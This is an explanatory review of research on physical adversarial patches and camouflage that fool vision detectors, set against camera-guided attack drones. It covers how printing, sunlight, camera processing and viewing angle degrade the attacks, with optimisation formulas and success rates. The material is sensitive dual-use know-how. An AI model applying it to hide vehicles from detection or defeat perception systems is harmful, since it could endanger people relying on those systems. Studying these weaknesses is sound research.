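# How lighting, viewing angle, distance and motion blur weaken physical adversarial attacks, and why diving drones are a hard test

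## What is a physical adversarial attack, and what must it survive?

A physical adversarial attack tries to make a computer-vision model err by changing a real object instead of the data inside the computer. The attacker computes a pattern designed to fool a vision model, prints or paints it, and fixes it to an object such as a road sign, a shirt or the roof of a truck. When a camera films the object, the pattern becomes part of the image the model processes. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, counted 69 papers on the subject, the earliest from 2016. The pattern stays the same once it is in place, but the attacker cannot control how a camera later views it, so a sticker that keeps a model from detecting a stop sign at three metres may fail at fifteen, from the side or at dusk.

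This difficulty is acute with attack drones. Terminal guidance is the steering of a drone or missile in the last seconds before it reaches its target. During those seconds, a camera-guided drone films the target, and its software steers by the target's position in the image. The distance shrinks throughout the approach and the viewing angle may change too, so a pattern meant to mislead the software has to work across a series of different views.

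### What a detector outputs, and how a pattern can change it

A classifier, the simplest kind of vision model, assigns one label to a whole image. A detector draws boxes around the objects in a scene and gives each box a label and a confidence score. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how YOLO v2, a fast detector of the time, works. The network divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. For each box, it predicts the position and size, the probability that the box contains an object, and a probability for each of 80 object classes. The software multiplies the object probability by the highest class probability, discards boxes that score below a threshold, and then removes boxes that mostly overlap a higher-scoring one.

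Whether an attack hides an object depends on the detector's score threshold. Suppose a box around a stop sign has an object probability of 0.6 and a stop-sign probability of 0.5. Its score is the product, 0.3, which is above YOLO v2's default threshold of 0.25. A pattern that lowers the score to 0.2 removes the sign from the output, even though the network's numbers have changed only a little. The version of Faster R-CNN (a slower detector that first proposes regions and then labels them) that Eykholt and colleagues tested has a default threshold of 0.8. The attacker must also get every box that covers the sign below the threshold, because a single remaining box counts as a detection.

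The patterns used in physical attacks derive from adversarial examples, which were first discovered in stored images. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines an adversarial example as an image that a person cannot tell from a correctly labeled original but that the model labels wrongly. Random noise causes such errors far less often, even when it is much stronger than the adversarial change. An attacker with white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's internals, can calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's error, and then shift all the pixels accordingly. Attackers with only black-box access lack that knowledge and often compute the pattern on a different model, hoping that it will also cause errors in the target model.

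A classic digital attack changes every pixel slightly, including the background, whereas an adversarial patch is confined to a bounded area but can change the colours there by any amount, so people can usually see it. More importantly, a digital attacker edits the image after the camera has taken it. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) points out that a printed decal instead changes the scene and has to go through the whole imaging process before it reaches the model. Adversarial camouflage goes through the same process but covers most or all of the object, which helps with curved surfaces and with views from several sides.

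### From the file to the detector

A pattern meant for the roof of a truck, such as a two-metre-wide square of coloured blotches, degrades at every step between the digital file and the camera. The printer has a limited range of inks, so it replaces the most vivid colours with duller ones. The pattern bends over the ribs and curves of the truck's surface, and reflections fall across it. Sunlight and shade change its brightness and tint, and neighbouring colours become hard to tell apart in deep shadow. Light scattered by the air between the truck and the camera lowers the contrast.

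The camera removes more of the pattern's detail. Its lens spreads each point of the scene into a small spot, which softens the sharpest edges. Movement during the exposure smears the pattern, and too much light turns its pale areas uniformly white. The sensor averages the light that falls on each pixel and adds noise. In one simulated aerial view that Shrestha and colleagues used, a two-metre decal drawn with 256 points to a side is only about 36 pixels wide. The camera's image processing then reconstructs colours, suppresses noise and compresses the file, which can discard fine texture. Shrinking the frame to the detector's input size merges neighbouring pixels again. Finally, the detector seldom places its box exactly on the object, so the pattern is shifted and slightly rescaled when it reaches the labelling step.

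### Printed images, and the objection from distance

Kurakin and colleagues made the first systematic test of whether adversarial examples survive such a chain. They altered photographs to mislead a standard image classifier, printed them on an office printer, photographed the prints with a phone and ran the classifier on the photos. With the coarsest of their three methods, which changed each pixel value by at most 16 steps out of 255, the classifier's top label was right for 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images, against 79.8% of the photographed clean ones. The subtlest method was far more effective than the coarsest on the original digital images, leaving only 1.0% of labels right. It was far less effective once the images were printed and photographed, when 60.0% of labels were right, against 71.1% for the clean prints.

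They measured such losses with a destruction rate, the share of successful digital adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly after they are printed and photographed. The rate was 12.5% for the coarse method and 72.2% for the subtle one. They also applied distortions one at a time by computer. Changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the examples from two of the methods and fewer than 20% from the third, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80 or 90% of those from the subtler methods. Losing fine detail therefore did much more damage than changing the light. These figures are for faint changes spread over whole images and should not be assumed to hold for a bold patch.

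Even for faint changes, the result depends on the set-up. When *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone, printing destroyed the ordinary perturbations and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. Perturbations computed to account for printing and photography survived, and in many cases reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero.

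Kurakin's group had held the phone roughly square to the page, in normal indoor light. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected that a car does not view a stop sign that way. They used three existing methods to alter 100 photographs of stop signs to mislead YOLO, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered with the iterative method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones. YOLO missed slightly more of the altered signs at the longer distance, but the attack had almost no effect there, because YOLO missed nearly as many of the clean signs.

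They then printed larger versions, still smaller than a real sign, attached them one at a time to a real stop sign and drove a car towards it. In one run, YOLO labelled an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They argued that a car that took a majority vote over its frames would come to no harm.

In Lu and colleagues' data, one pattern, which was computed against a classifier and had a coarser texture, worked better at 1.5 metres than at 0.5. Each pattern had some distance at which it worked best, so moving farther away did not always weaken it. None of the three methods allowed for changing views. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could construct an example that stayed adversarial under most viewing conditions, and said that if nobody could, the subject might become little more than a curiosity.

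### Optimising for many views at once

The answer came within months. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, or EOT, which builds the changing views into the search for the pattern:

$$\arg\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

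Here *x* is the object's original surface and *x′* the altered one. *t* is a random change in viewing conditions, drawn from a chosen collection *T*. It might combine a rotation with a slightly greater distance, dimmer light and some camera noise. *t(x′)* is the picture the classifier would receive, and *P* is the probability it gives to *y\**, the wrong label the attacker wants. 𝔼 is the average over the draws, so the first term is high when the altered surface yields the wrong label on average over many views. In the second term, *d* measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

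Nobody can compute the average over all possible views, so the optimiser draws a small batch of them, adjusts the surface to improve the attack's average result across that batch, and repeats with a new batch. For a detector, the attacker can replace the first term with the highest stop-sign score in any box and minimise it.

To test the method, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface optimised to make a classifier label it a rifle. They took 100 photographs while walking round it. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, a kind of turtle in 2 and something else in 16. A baseball meant to be labelled an espresso was less successful, getting that label in 59 photographs.

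This refuted the broad objection that no pattern could survive a change of viewpoint, but a narrower objection remained. The collection *T* for the turtle allowed any rotation and let the brightness halve or double, but the simulated camera distance ran only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, and EOT gives no guarantee outside the range that the attacker chose. With a wider range, the pattern generally needs larger and more visible changes. A pattern can also do well on average over all the draws and still fail at every steep angle.

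Two further penalties often accompany EOT. The non-printability score, NPS, comes from work by Mahmood Sharif and colleagues on printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, give it as

$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p\in R}\;\prod_{p\in P}\lvert \hat p-p\rvert$$

where *R* is the set of colours in the pattern and *P* a set of printable colours. For each colour in the pattern one multiplies together its distances from all the printable ones. If it matches any of them exactly, one factor is zero and the colour costs nothing; a colour far from all of them costs a lot. The score is only as good as the list *P*, and Shrestha and colleagues complain that most studies use a generic list and never measure the printer.

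Total variation is a smoothness penalty:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\sum_{i,j}\lvert\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j}\rvert+\lvert\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j}\rvert$$

Total variation adds up the differences between each point of the pattern and its neighbours below and to the right, so a fine chequerboard scores high and a few broad blotches score low. When Eykholt and colleagues moved from attacking classifiers to attacking detectors, they found that their earlier penalty, on the overall size of the change, produced pixelated patterns that lost their effect as the camera moved away. Penalising total variation produced smoother patterns that worked from further away.

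### Counting successes

Most papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of images in which the attack causes the intended error. The raw figure can be very misleading because detectors also miss unaltered objects, and because any large object laid on a vehicle hides part of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone takes 200 pictures of a truck in each of three conditions, from the same positions.

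| On the roof | Images in which the detector misses the truck | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 25% |
| Plain grey panel, same size as the patch | 110 | 55% |
| Adversarial patch | 130 | 65% |

A paper could accurately report that the patch hid the truck in 65% of images. The truck was also missed in 25% of images without a patch, so the attack gain is 40 percentage points. Compared with a plain grey panel of the same size, the gain is only 10 points. If every image missed without a patch is also missed with the grey panel, and every image missed with the panel is also missed with the patch, then 50 of the 130 misses would have happened anyway, 60 come from covering the roof, and 20 come from the computed pattern. The truck's owner may care only about the 40-point gain, most of which a grey panel would provide. The 10-point gain is the relevant measure of whether adversarial optimisation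 works.

Some researchers deal with the first problem in how they define ASR. Eykholt and colleagues count a view only if the classifier reads the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle, and Shrestha and colleagues count only vehicles that the model finds in the untouched frame. In the truck example, this rule leaves 150 images, and the patch scores 53% (80 images) against 40% (60 images) for the panel. The control is still necessary. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulated aerial images, one of their patches made the detector YOLOv8n miss 6.3% of the vehicles it had found before, and an ordinary printed design of the same size made it miss 3.7%.

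### From classifiers to detectors

Eykholt and colleagues also answered the argument from distance, with experiments on road signs. They optimised their pattern over real photographs of signs from various distances and angles as well as over synthetic changes, and confined it to black and white stickers that resembled graffiti. A sign-reading classifier labelled the stickered stop sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 test positions, which were 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off-centre, and in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car. It read the clean sign correctly throughout.

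However, the team had cropped each picture to the sign by hand before the classifier received it. In October 2017, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same images and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that cropping a sign tightly and resizing it to a standard square removes most of the effect of distance and slant, which the attack was supposed to survive. A detector has to locate the sign itself, draws its box slightly wrong, and also uses pixels around the sign. The original study offers some support for this: with looser, partly random crops, the share of images to which one of the two classifiers gave the intended wrong label fell to about 70%, although it misread the sign in some way in 90%. Lu and colleagues claimed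 only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that misled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

Two months later, members of the same group produced such an attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They optimised three patterns, each covering the whole face of a stop sign, using frames from a dozen videos filmed while approaching the sign. All three fooled Faster R-CNN when added to video digitally. When the signs were printed and filmed from a passing car, only the most extreme pattern worked at all reliably, and small stickers mostly failed.

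They also counted detections of an ordinary stop sign nearby. Faster R-CNN detected the sign with the mildest pattern in 65.4% of frames and the ordinary sign in 58.3%, so the pattern had a raw miss rate of about 35% but an attack gain of minus 7 points. For the most extreme pattern, the figures were 37.3% and 73.7%, a gain of 36 points. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary sign was 20 inches across and the printed ones were 30. A smaller sign is easier to miss, which probably makes the attacks look weaker than they were.

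In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues applied their own attack method to object detectors. In videos that began 30 feet from the sign and ended when it left the frame, YOLO v2 missed a sign covered by an adversarial poster in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to compute the pattern, missed a sign with two stickers in 58.9% of frames indoors and 18.9% outdoors. These rates have no clean-sign baseline, so it is unknown how much the attack increased misses. The team reported that the attack failed in poor light, at long range or at sharp angles because the camera recorded the sign's shape, colour and lettering but not the pattern's finer detail, so the detector found the sign again.

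Physical patterns can mislead detectors from a range of views, but that range is limited. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) define a pattern's operational envelope as the set of viewing conditions in which it still works once fixed in place. They argue that evaluations should report this envelope instead of a single success rate. They rebuilt real scenes as three-dimensional computer models, attached a pattern once, and rendered it from many distances and directions. Patterns that worked from the view they were made for often failed outside a narrow envelope. Using expectation over transformation (EOT) with realistic geometry widened the envelope, while the non-printability score (NPS) and total variation mainly affected how printable or smooth the pattern was.

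## How do printing, sunlight and the camera change the pattern's colours?

The colour of a printed pattern in an image depends on the ink, the light falling on it and how the camera converts light into pixel values. The same orange vinyl can come out bright orange at noon, brown in the shadow of a building and almost white where the sun glints off it. An attacker picks the orange for its effect on a model, so any of these shifts might spoil the attack. Experiments have given conflicting results on how much the shifts matter.

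### From ink to pixel value

Ink absorbs part of the light that hits it. Red ink on a matt sheet absorbs most of the green and blue and scatters the red in all directions, so it looks much the same from every angle. Halving the light halves what the sheet reflects, and if the light contains little blue, the sheet can reflect little blue. A glossy surface also reflects some light from its top layer, as a mirror would, without the light passing through the ink. This reflection has the colour of the sun or sky and reaches a camera only from certain directions, so glare can cross a pattern and disappear as the camera moves.

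Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, a benchmark that pastes patches onto 14,651 road signs in real street photographs, describe changes of light with a simple formula:

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

Here *P* is the pattern's original value at some point and *P′* is its value in the photograph, while α sets the contrast and β the brightness. Both α and β come from the real sign in each picture, with β set to the value of the sign's darker tones and α to the gap between its darker and lighter tones.

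In an invented example, a dark blotch has the value 0.1 and a pale one 0.7, on a scale where 1.0 is the most the sensor can record. The gap between them is 0.6. Shade that cuts the light to a quarter reduces the values to 0.025 and 0.175, so the gap is only 0.15 and the sensor's noise is large in comparison. Glare that adds 0.5 would raise the original values to 0.6 and 1.2, but the sensor records 1.2 as 1.0, so the gap shrinks to 0.4. If the glare adds 0.9 or more, the sensor records both blotches as 1.0 and the pattern disappears.

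Cameras correct for some of this. In dim light, automatic exposure lets in light for longer or amplifies the signal. Either would bring the shaded blotches back to 0.1 and 0.7, though amplification also raises the noise. But a camera usually sets one exposure for the whole frame, so a truck under trees beside a sunlit field stays dark. White balance multiplies red, green and blue by separate factors to make grey objects look grey. If the evening sun delivers a third less blue, multiplying blue by 1.5 restores the balance. No single set of factors suits a roof half in sunlight and half in shadow, because the shadowed half gets mostly bluish light from the sky.

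### What a printer can reproduce

A printer's gamut is the range of colours it can produce with given inks on a given material. Printing software replaces any colour outside the gamut with one on its edge. Attackers usually account for this with the non-printability score. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) gives a simpler formula for the score that uses only each colour's squared distance to the nearest printable colour.

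Few researchers check how the printer changes the colours. *DOEPatch* (2023) reports a test with a 30-centimetre patch printed on a white cotton T-shirt and photographed with a phone. It compares the spread of hues in the photograph with that in the digital file, and credits the non-printability score with greatly reducing the loss of colour. The photographed patch was also less smooth than the file. This comparison can't separate the printer's errors from those caused by the phone and the lighting.

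Shrestha and colleagues came closer to measuring the printer alone. They printed a chart of 216 colours on the material they meant to use, scanned it, and compared each colour with the one requested. The median difference was 14.4 on CIEDE2000, a scale of perceived colour difference where 1 is just about noticeable. For one colour in twenty, the difference was about 25 or more. The printed colours were also less vivid, with average chroma (distance from grey) falling 46%, from 60.1 to 32.7. Because a scanner lights the page evenly and up close, these figures cover the ink and the material but leave out gloss, daylight and the camera.

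### Do printable inks weaken the attack?

A duller palette should limit what an attacker can do. Shrestha and colleagues tested this in simulation by comparing two versions of a two-metre roof decal. One drew its colours from an evenly spaced cube of digital colours, which is the usual assumption, and the other used only colours the printer had produced, taken from the measured chart. The team rendered vehicles in a computer-generated city from altitudes of roughly 19 to 63 metres, at three times of day, in clear weather and without motion blur. They optimised the decals on images of seven vehicles and tested them on 2,534 images of three others, a box truck and two pickups. The two versions shared all 17 recorded optimisation settings, and the team ran each three times with different random seeds.

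They then tested the decals on four detectors and seven segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. These eleven models gave thirteen test conditions because the team ran CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that labels whatever a text prompt describes, with three prompts. An attack on a segmentation model counted as successful if the predicted vehicle area matched the true one well enough on the untouched image but not with the decal in place.

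| Model | Type | Success with colour-cube inks | Success with measured inks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 65.5% | 77.5% | +12.0 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 10.6% | 14.7% | +4.1 |
| SegFormer-B2 | Segmentation | 1.2% | 1.7% | +0.5 |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | Segmentation | 3.7% | 3.5% | −0.3 |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | Text-prompted segmentation | 55.3% | 43.4% | −12.0 |
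| FCOS | Detector | 6.6% | 5.6% | −1.0 |
| YOLOv8n | Detector | 6.2% | 4.4% | −1.8 |

*Averages over three runs. The differences come from unrounded rates.*

Printable colours therefore helped against some models and hurt against others. Against DeepLabv3 and the two SegFormers, the worst run with measured inks beat the best run with the colour cube. Measured inks also tended to do better against two other segmentation models, but the runs overlapped. The colour cube did slightly better against UPerNet-Swin-T, though the difference is within the noise. It did clearly better against CLIPSeg with two of the three prompts; with the third, CLIPSeg found no vehicles even without a decal. The largest gain from measured inks, 12 points against DeepLabv3, applies to only about a quarter of the test set, because the model found just 678 of the 2,534 vehicles in the untouched images.

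The choice of inks hardly mattered for detectors because neither decal worked. An ordinary printed design of the same size made the four detectors stop detecting between 1.1% and 4.9% of vehicles, and neither decal beat it by more than 2.6 percentage points.

Shrestha and colleagues investigated why printable inks could help. A duller palette may push the optimiser towards simpler patterns that survive being captured by a camera. They made eleven more decals against SegFormer-B0, changing only the palette. Raising the chroma of the eight measured colours to about the level of the colour cube left the success rate almost unchanged, at 14.2% to 14.6% against 15.1%. Halving the chroma lowered it to 10.3%. The number of colours had no consistent effect, with palettes of 3, 5, 8, 16 and 32 printable colours scoring 11.0%, 11.9%, 15.1%, 10.7% and 12.6%. The choice of hues did matter. Three palettes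 with the same number of colours, lightness and chroma as the measured set, but with hues drawn at random, scored 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%.

The team does not settle what causes the advantage. Printability may have little to do with it, because the palettes of 16 and 32 colours came from the same printed chart but scored close to the colour cube's 10.6% average. The advantage may instead come from one lucky selection of eight colours. But each palette was run only once, and the team estimates that differences below about four points could be chance.

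Another reason for caution about the SegFormer-B0 result is that the decal's advantage depends on the control used. The study's usual control, an ordinary cargo marking, made the model lose 0.1% of the vehicles, while a plain grey square of the same size made it lose 8.2%. The measured-ink decal made it lose 12.7% in the run that the team compared with the square. That is about 12.6 points more than the marking but only 4.5 more than the square.

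### The cost of all the constraints together

In the same study, the success rate of a smaller decal, 1.2 metres wide, fell much more steeply, from 4.2% to 0.1% on SegFormer-B0, when the team imposed their full set of realism constraints. These removed detail too fine for the camera to resolve, favoured smooth areas, restricted the palette and kept the decal close to an ordinary cargo marking. The number of values the optimiser could adjust fell from 196,608 to 378.

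The drop can't be attributed to printing alone. The team reports no fully trained results for the intermediate steps, so each constraint's share of the drop is unknown, and the resemblance to a cargo marking has more to do with appearance than with physics. The starting rate was also very low. In another comparison, between two-metre decals viewed from almost directly above, the rate fell from 55.5% without the constraints to 22.3% with them, although the constrained decal had twice as many optimisation steps.

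The team also compared the effect of these constraints with the effect of making one decal work across many views. They first fitted a separate decal to each of 24 overhead images. With unrestricted colours and detail, these decals made SegFormer-B0 lose 47.0% of the vehicle pixels outside the area they covered. Applying the full constraints to make the decals printable roughly halved the loss, to 26.2%. A single unrestricted decal that had to work for every vehicle, altitude and placement caused a loss of 6.5%, about a seventh of that from the separate unrestricted decals, and adding the constraints reduced it to 3.0%.

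### Exact colour matters less than contrast

A pattern can lose much of its colour and keep some of its effect. An experiment in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (Shao, 2023) suggests that this may be because the effect depends more on fine detail than on exact colours. Shao made a patch that causes an image classifier to output a chosen wrong label. Pasted digitally into 1,000 photographs, it succeeded 89.4% of the time. The rate was 90.8% when Shao added the same amount to every colour value, and 83.3% when the values were changed at random by up to 20%. A slight blur, which averages each point with its immediate neighbours, cut the rate to 47.8%.

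The classifier evidently responded more to differences between neighbouring points than to any particular colour. Blur removes those differences, while an even shift of colour preserves them. This fits the earlier finding by Kurakin's group that blur did far more damage than changes in brightness, and extends it to a bold patch.

Shao also optimised a low-contrast patch, confined to about a quarter of the brightness range, which proved more fragile. It succeeded in 74.2% of images, and a uniform shift did not reduce that rate, but random changes of up to 20% cut it to 27.3% and blur cut it to 10.1%. Deep shade and haze also compress the range of brightness, so they may make an ordinary patch similarly vulnerable to noise and blur, though Shao did not test that combination.

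A printer turns a given orange into the same duller orange wherever it appears, and it may turn two different vivid oranges into one, which can erase a boundary in the pattern. Random colour changes don't imitate a printer well, because neither an even shift nor a little random noise would erase that boundary.

### Sunlight and shade

In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the measured-ink decal succeeded against SegFormer-B0 in 17.4% of morning images, 11.8% of midday images and 10.8% of evening images. Moving the camera from overhead to a steep slant reduced the success rate from 28.9% to zero, and the team concluded that geometry matters more than light over the range they sampled. That range included only three fixed positions of the sun, all under a clear sky, and the figure for each time of day combines all angles and altitudes.

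Hingun and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their patch-rendering method, lighting and the patch's position on the sign had the largest effects on the attack success rate, and perspective had a somewhat smaller effect. The disagreement probably comes partly from the pictures. Street photographs from around the world contain many more kinds of light than the simulation's three clear times of day, and a camera on a road mostly photographs signs from near the front, whereas the simulated drone viewed vehicles from straight above to 70 degrees off. Which factor matters most depends on how widely each one varies. Under Hingun and colleagues' more realistic rendering, existing attacks failed on most of the images.

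Attackers can try to prepare a pattern for changing light, but this is difficult with a 3D model built from photographs, because a photograph does not separate the paint's colour from the light that fell on it. One popular technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, reconstructs an object as a cloud of small soft blobs, each with a colour that may vary with the viewing direction. An optimiser that adjusts those colours can give a car one pattern from the left and another from the right, which ordinary paint cannot reproduce. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore store the surface's own colour separately from its roughness, its metallic sheen and the surrounding light. They alter only the surface colour, and re-render the car under many different lights while optimising the camouflage.

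In a driving simulator with six kinds of light and weather, the average precision (AP) of six detectors averaged 61.3% for the plain car and 6.8% for the camouflaged one. AP falls both when a detector misses objects and when it reports false ones. Without the relightable model, AP for the camouflaged car averaged 12.6%. Relighting therefore helped, but most of the drop in AP occurred without it.

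They also printed the camouflage and several rival designs on stickers for a 1:24 scale toy car, and photographed the car from 20 to 50 centimetres away in strong, normal and low light. They used YOLOv3 as the detector.

| Pattern on the toy car | AP in strong light | AP in normal light | AP in low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| R-PGA | 30.3% | 18.5% | 36.4% |
| ACTIVE | 34.7% | 24.3% | 39.6% |
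| GCAC | 63.5% | 23.5% | 81.5% |
| DTA | 78.7% | 80.4% | 90.7% |

The detector found the plain car equally well in all three lights, so the lighting alone did not make the car harder to detect. But it greatly changed how well some of the patterns worked. GCAC was nearly as good as R-PGA in normal light and close to useless in low light. R-PGA weakened less, but its AP still doubled between normal and low light. The experiment had no plain sticker as a control, but DTA barely lowered AP in low light, which suggests that covering the car with a pattern is not enough to hide it. The test also used a toy car at arm's length under a lamp, which is a poor guide to how sun and sky light a full-size truck.

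*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports a different trend. A printed patch, filmed with a phone at five light levels, grew weaker as the light grew stronger. On the toy car, most patterns were weaker in strong light than in normal light, but weakest in low light. The two sets of light levels have no common scale, and a pattern could well work best at one level and weaken in brighter or dimmer light. Newer designs still have this problem. In tests of patches worn by people, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found that even the patches that performed well remained sensitive to lighting.

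### Training with simulated weather

An easier way to prepare a pattern is to add artificial weather to the training images. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) optimised patches against a YOLOv3 detector trained on overhead pictures of cars. Some patches lay on the roof, some formed strips around three sides of the car and some lay along two sides. During optimisation, they randomly varied the scale, rotation, brightness and contrast of every patch. For half of the patches, they also applied one of seven randomly chosen treatments to each training image: brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog, an autumn tint or no change.

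Woo and Lee mainly measure the average percentage by which a patch lowers the detector's objectness score, its estimate that a box contains an object. Training with simulated weather weakened the patches in all six comparisons (three placements, each tested with and without simulated weather). On test images without simulated weather, the roof patch lowered the score by 72.6% when trained without weather and by 53.8% when trained with it. Even on test images with simulated weather, the figures were 64.1% and 54.4%. Woo and Lee suggest that fog, snow and strong changes of brightness push the optimisation in conflicting directions and partly obscure the patch during training.

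Their other measure, mean average precision (mAP), gave the opposite result. mAP is the AP averaged over object classes, and a lower value means a stronger attack. It was lower with the weather-trained patches in all six comparisons. For the roof patch in clear images, it was 4.1% with weather training and 6.0% without, compared with 56.2% for cars without a patch. Woo and Lee describe the two measures as consistent, which is true for the contrast between optimised and random patches but not for the effect of weather training.

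The measures can differ because mAP also falls when a detector draws extra false boxes, and because it depends on how the scores rank against each other as well as how far they drop. Woo and Lee do not report which of these happened, so their experiment does not firmly establish whether weather training helps an attacker. The differences in mAP between the two kinds of training are small compared with the drop that both caused. Simulated weather alone cut the detector's mAP on unpatched cars from 56.2% to 34.2%.

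Another part of the experiment confirms that contrast matters. With a moderate smoothness penalty, the strips around the car lowered the objectness score by 80.8%. When Woo and Lee raised the penalty until the strips were almost a single colour, the reduction fell to 47.2%.

### Differences between cameras

A chip called the image signal processor reconstructs colour, reduces noise, sets the white balance and adjusts the tones in a camera's images. Manufacturers keep the details private, and according to *All You Need is RAW* (2021), users of hardware processors do not know how the individual steps behave.

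The same light can therefore produce different colours in different cameras. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) added an adversarial change directly to raw sensor data and ran the result through several processors, each of which turned it into a different pattern of colours. A change designed to work with only one processor carried over to the others in fewer than 8% of cases. That selectivity was deliberate, and the change was made to data inside the camera, so the result doesn't measure how often a printed patch fails by accident.

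In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues used two conventional cameras and four phones to photograph one person carrying a printed patch and another standing nearby without one. With AdvPatch, an older design, the detector YOLOv5 missed the person carrying the patch in 35% of the Canon's images, 20% of the Sony's and none of the iPhone's. It consistently detected the person without a patch, and a patch of random noise didn't work on any camera. Each rate comes from only 20 images, but the difference between seven misses on the Canon and none on the iPhone is unlikely to be due to chance.

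The team then included the camera in the optimisation by training a neural network to imitate an image processor with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise reduction. They alternated between 20 steps of improving the patch and 20 steps of changing the settings to weaken it as much as possible. The finished patch hid the person in 90% to 100% of images on every camera.

Modelling the camera explains only part of this success. Even without a camera model, the team's patch averaged 70.0% across the six cameras, against 17.5% for AdvPatch, so something else in their method accounts for most of the improvement. Adding a camera model with randomly varied settings did not help, as the average was 68.3%. Choosing the most harmful settings instead raised the average to 95.8%.

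Lou and colleagues found something similar with light and viewpoint. They kept a running record of the conditions in which their camouflage did worst and trained on those more often, which lowered the average AP in their simulator from 9.7% to 6.8%. Searching for bad conditions therefore appears to prepare a pattern better than expectation over transformation, which optimises for the average. But the search can only find conditions that the simulation contains, and Wei and colleagues' processor leaves out exposure time, aperture and the amplification of the sensor's signal, the settings a camera changes when the light changes.

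### How much light and print matter, and where measurements are missing

Within the tested ranges, printing matters less than light and the camera. Restricting a decal to real inks changed its success rate by at most about 12 percentage points, up or down, and usually by far less. Light and the camera can determine whether a pattern works if its designer ignored them, as the results for GCAC and AdvPatch show. Careful optimisation considerably reduces their effect. These findings apply to daylight or lamplight in which the detector easily finds the unaltered object.

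None of these experiments took place at night. A camera in near-darkness amplifies its signal heavily, and many low-light cameras record no colour, which would leave only the differences in lightness between the inks. Shrestha and colleagues' random palettes had matching lightness and still ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%, so hue mattered to at least one model. A pattern that relies on hue would therefore lose some of its effect in a monochrome image, but none of these studies measured how much.

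Thermal cameras record the heat that a surface gives off, so two inks at the same temperature look nearly alike in the image whatever their colours. Sunlight warms dark ink more than pale ink, which might leave a faint trace of the pattern, but there is no particular reason to expect a design optimised for visible colours to work in that form.

Shrestha and colleagues included some shine in the random variations they used for optimisation, and Lou and colleagues modelled roughness and metallic sheen, but neither team reports success rates when saturated glare from the sun washes out part of the pattern. Glossy vinyl on a flat roof could produce such glare from some directions, and so could rain on a matt print, because a film of water adds a mirror-like layer.

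## How far off-centre can the camera be before the attack fails?

A flat patch usually works best from the direction its designer planned for, often straight on, and weakens as the camera moves to one side. There is no general cut-off angle. One simulated roof decal lost about three-quarters of its effect by 35 degrees, while some printed patches on signs and household objects were as effective beyond 45 degrees as they were head-on. The difference comes partly from geometry and partly from how widely the designer varied the view when computing the pattern.

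### How a tilted pattern shrinks

A flat panel looks narrower when a camera views it at a slant, an effect called foreshortening. Let θ be the angle between the camera's line of sight and a line perpendicular to the panel, so that θ is zero when the camera faces the panel squarely. A panel of width *w* then has an apparent width of

$$w' = w\cos\theta$$

Only the dimension that tilts away from the camera shrinks. The panel keeps 87% of its width at 30 degrees, 50% at 60 degrees and 26% at 75 degrees. The loss accelerates with the angle, so going from 60 to 75 degrees removes nearly twice as much of the original width as going from zero to 30.

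The two-metre roof decal in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation is about 36 pixels wide from directly above. Seen from the same distance at an angle, it would still measure 36 pixels in one direction, but the other would shrink to 31 pixels at 30 degrees from vertical, 18 at 60 degrees and 9 at 75 degrees. At 75 degrees, a round blotch four pixels across would be only one pixel wide in that direction, and the sensor would blend it with its neighbours. Moving closer would restore the lost pixels, but the blotch would still look squashed. This may change the decal's effect on a model, because an optimiser picks shapes as well as colours for that effect.

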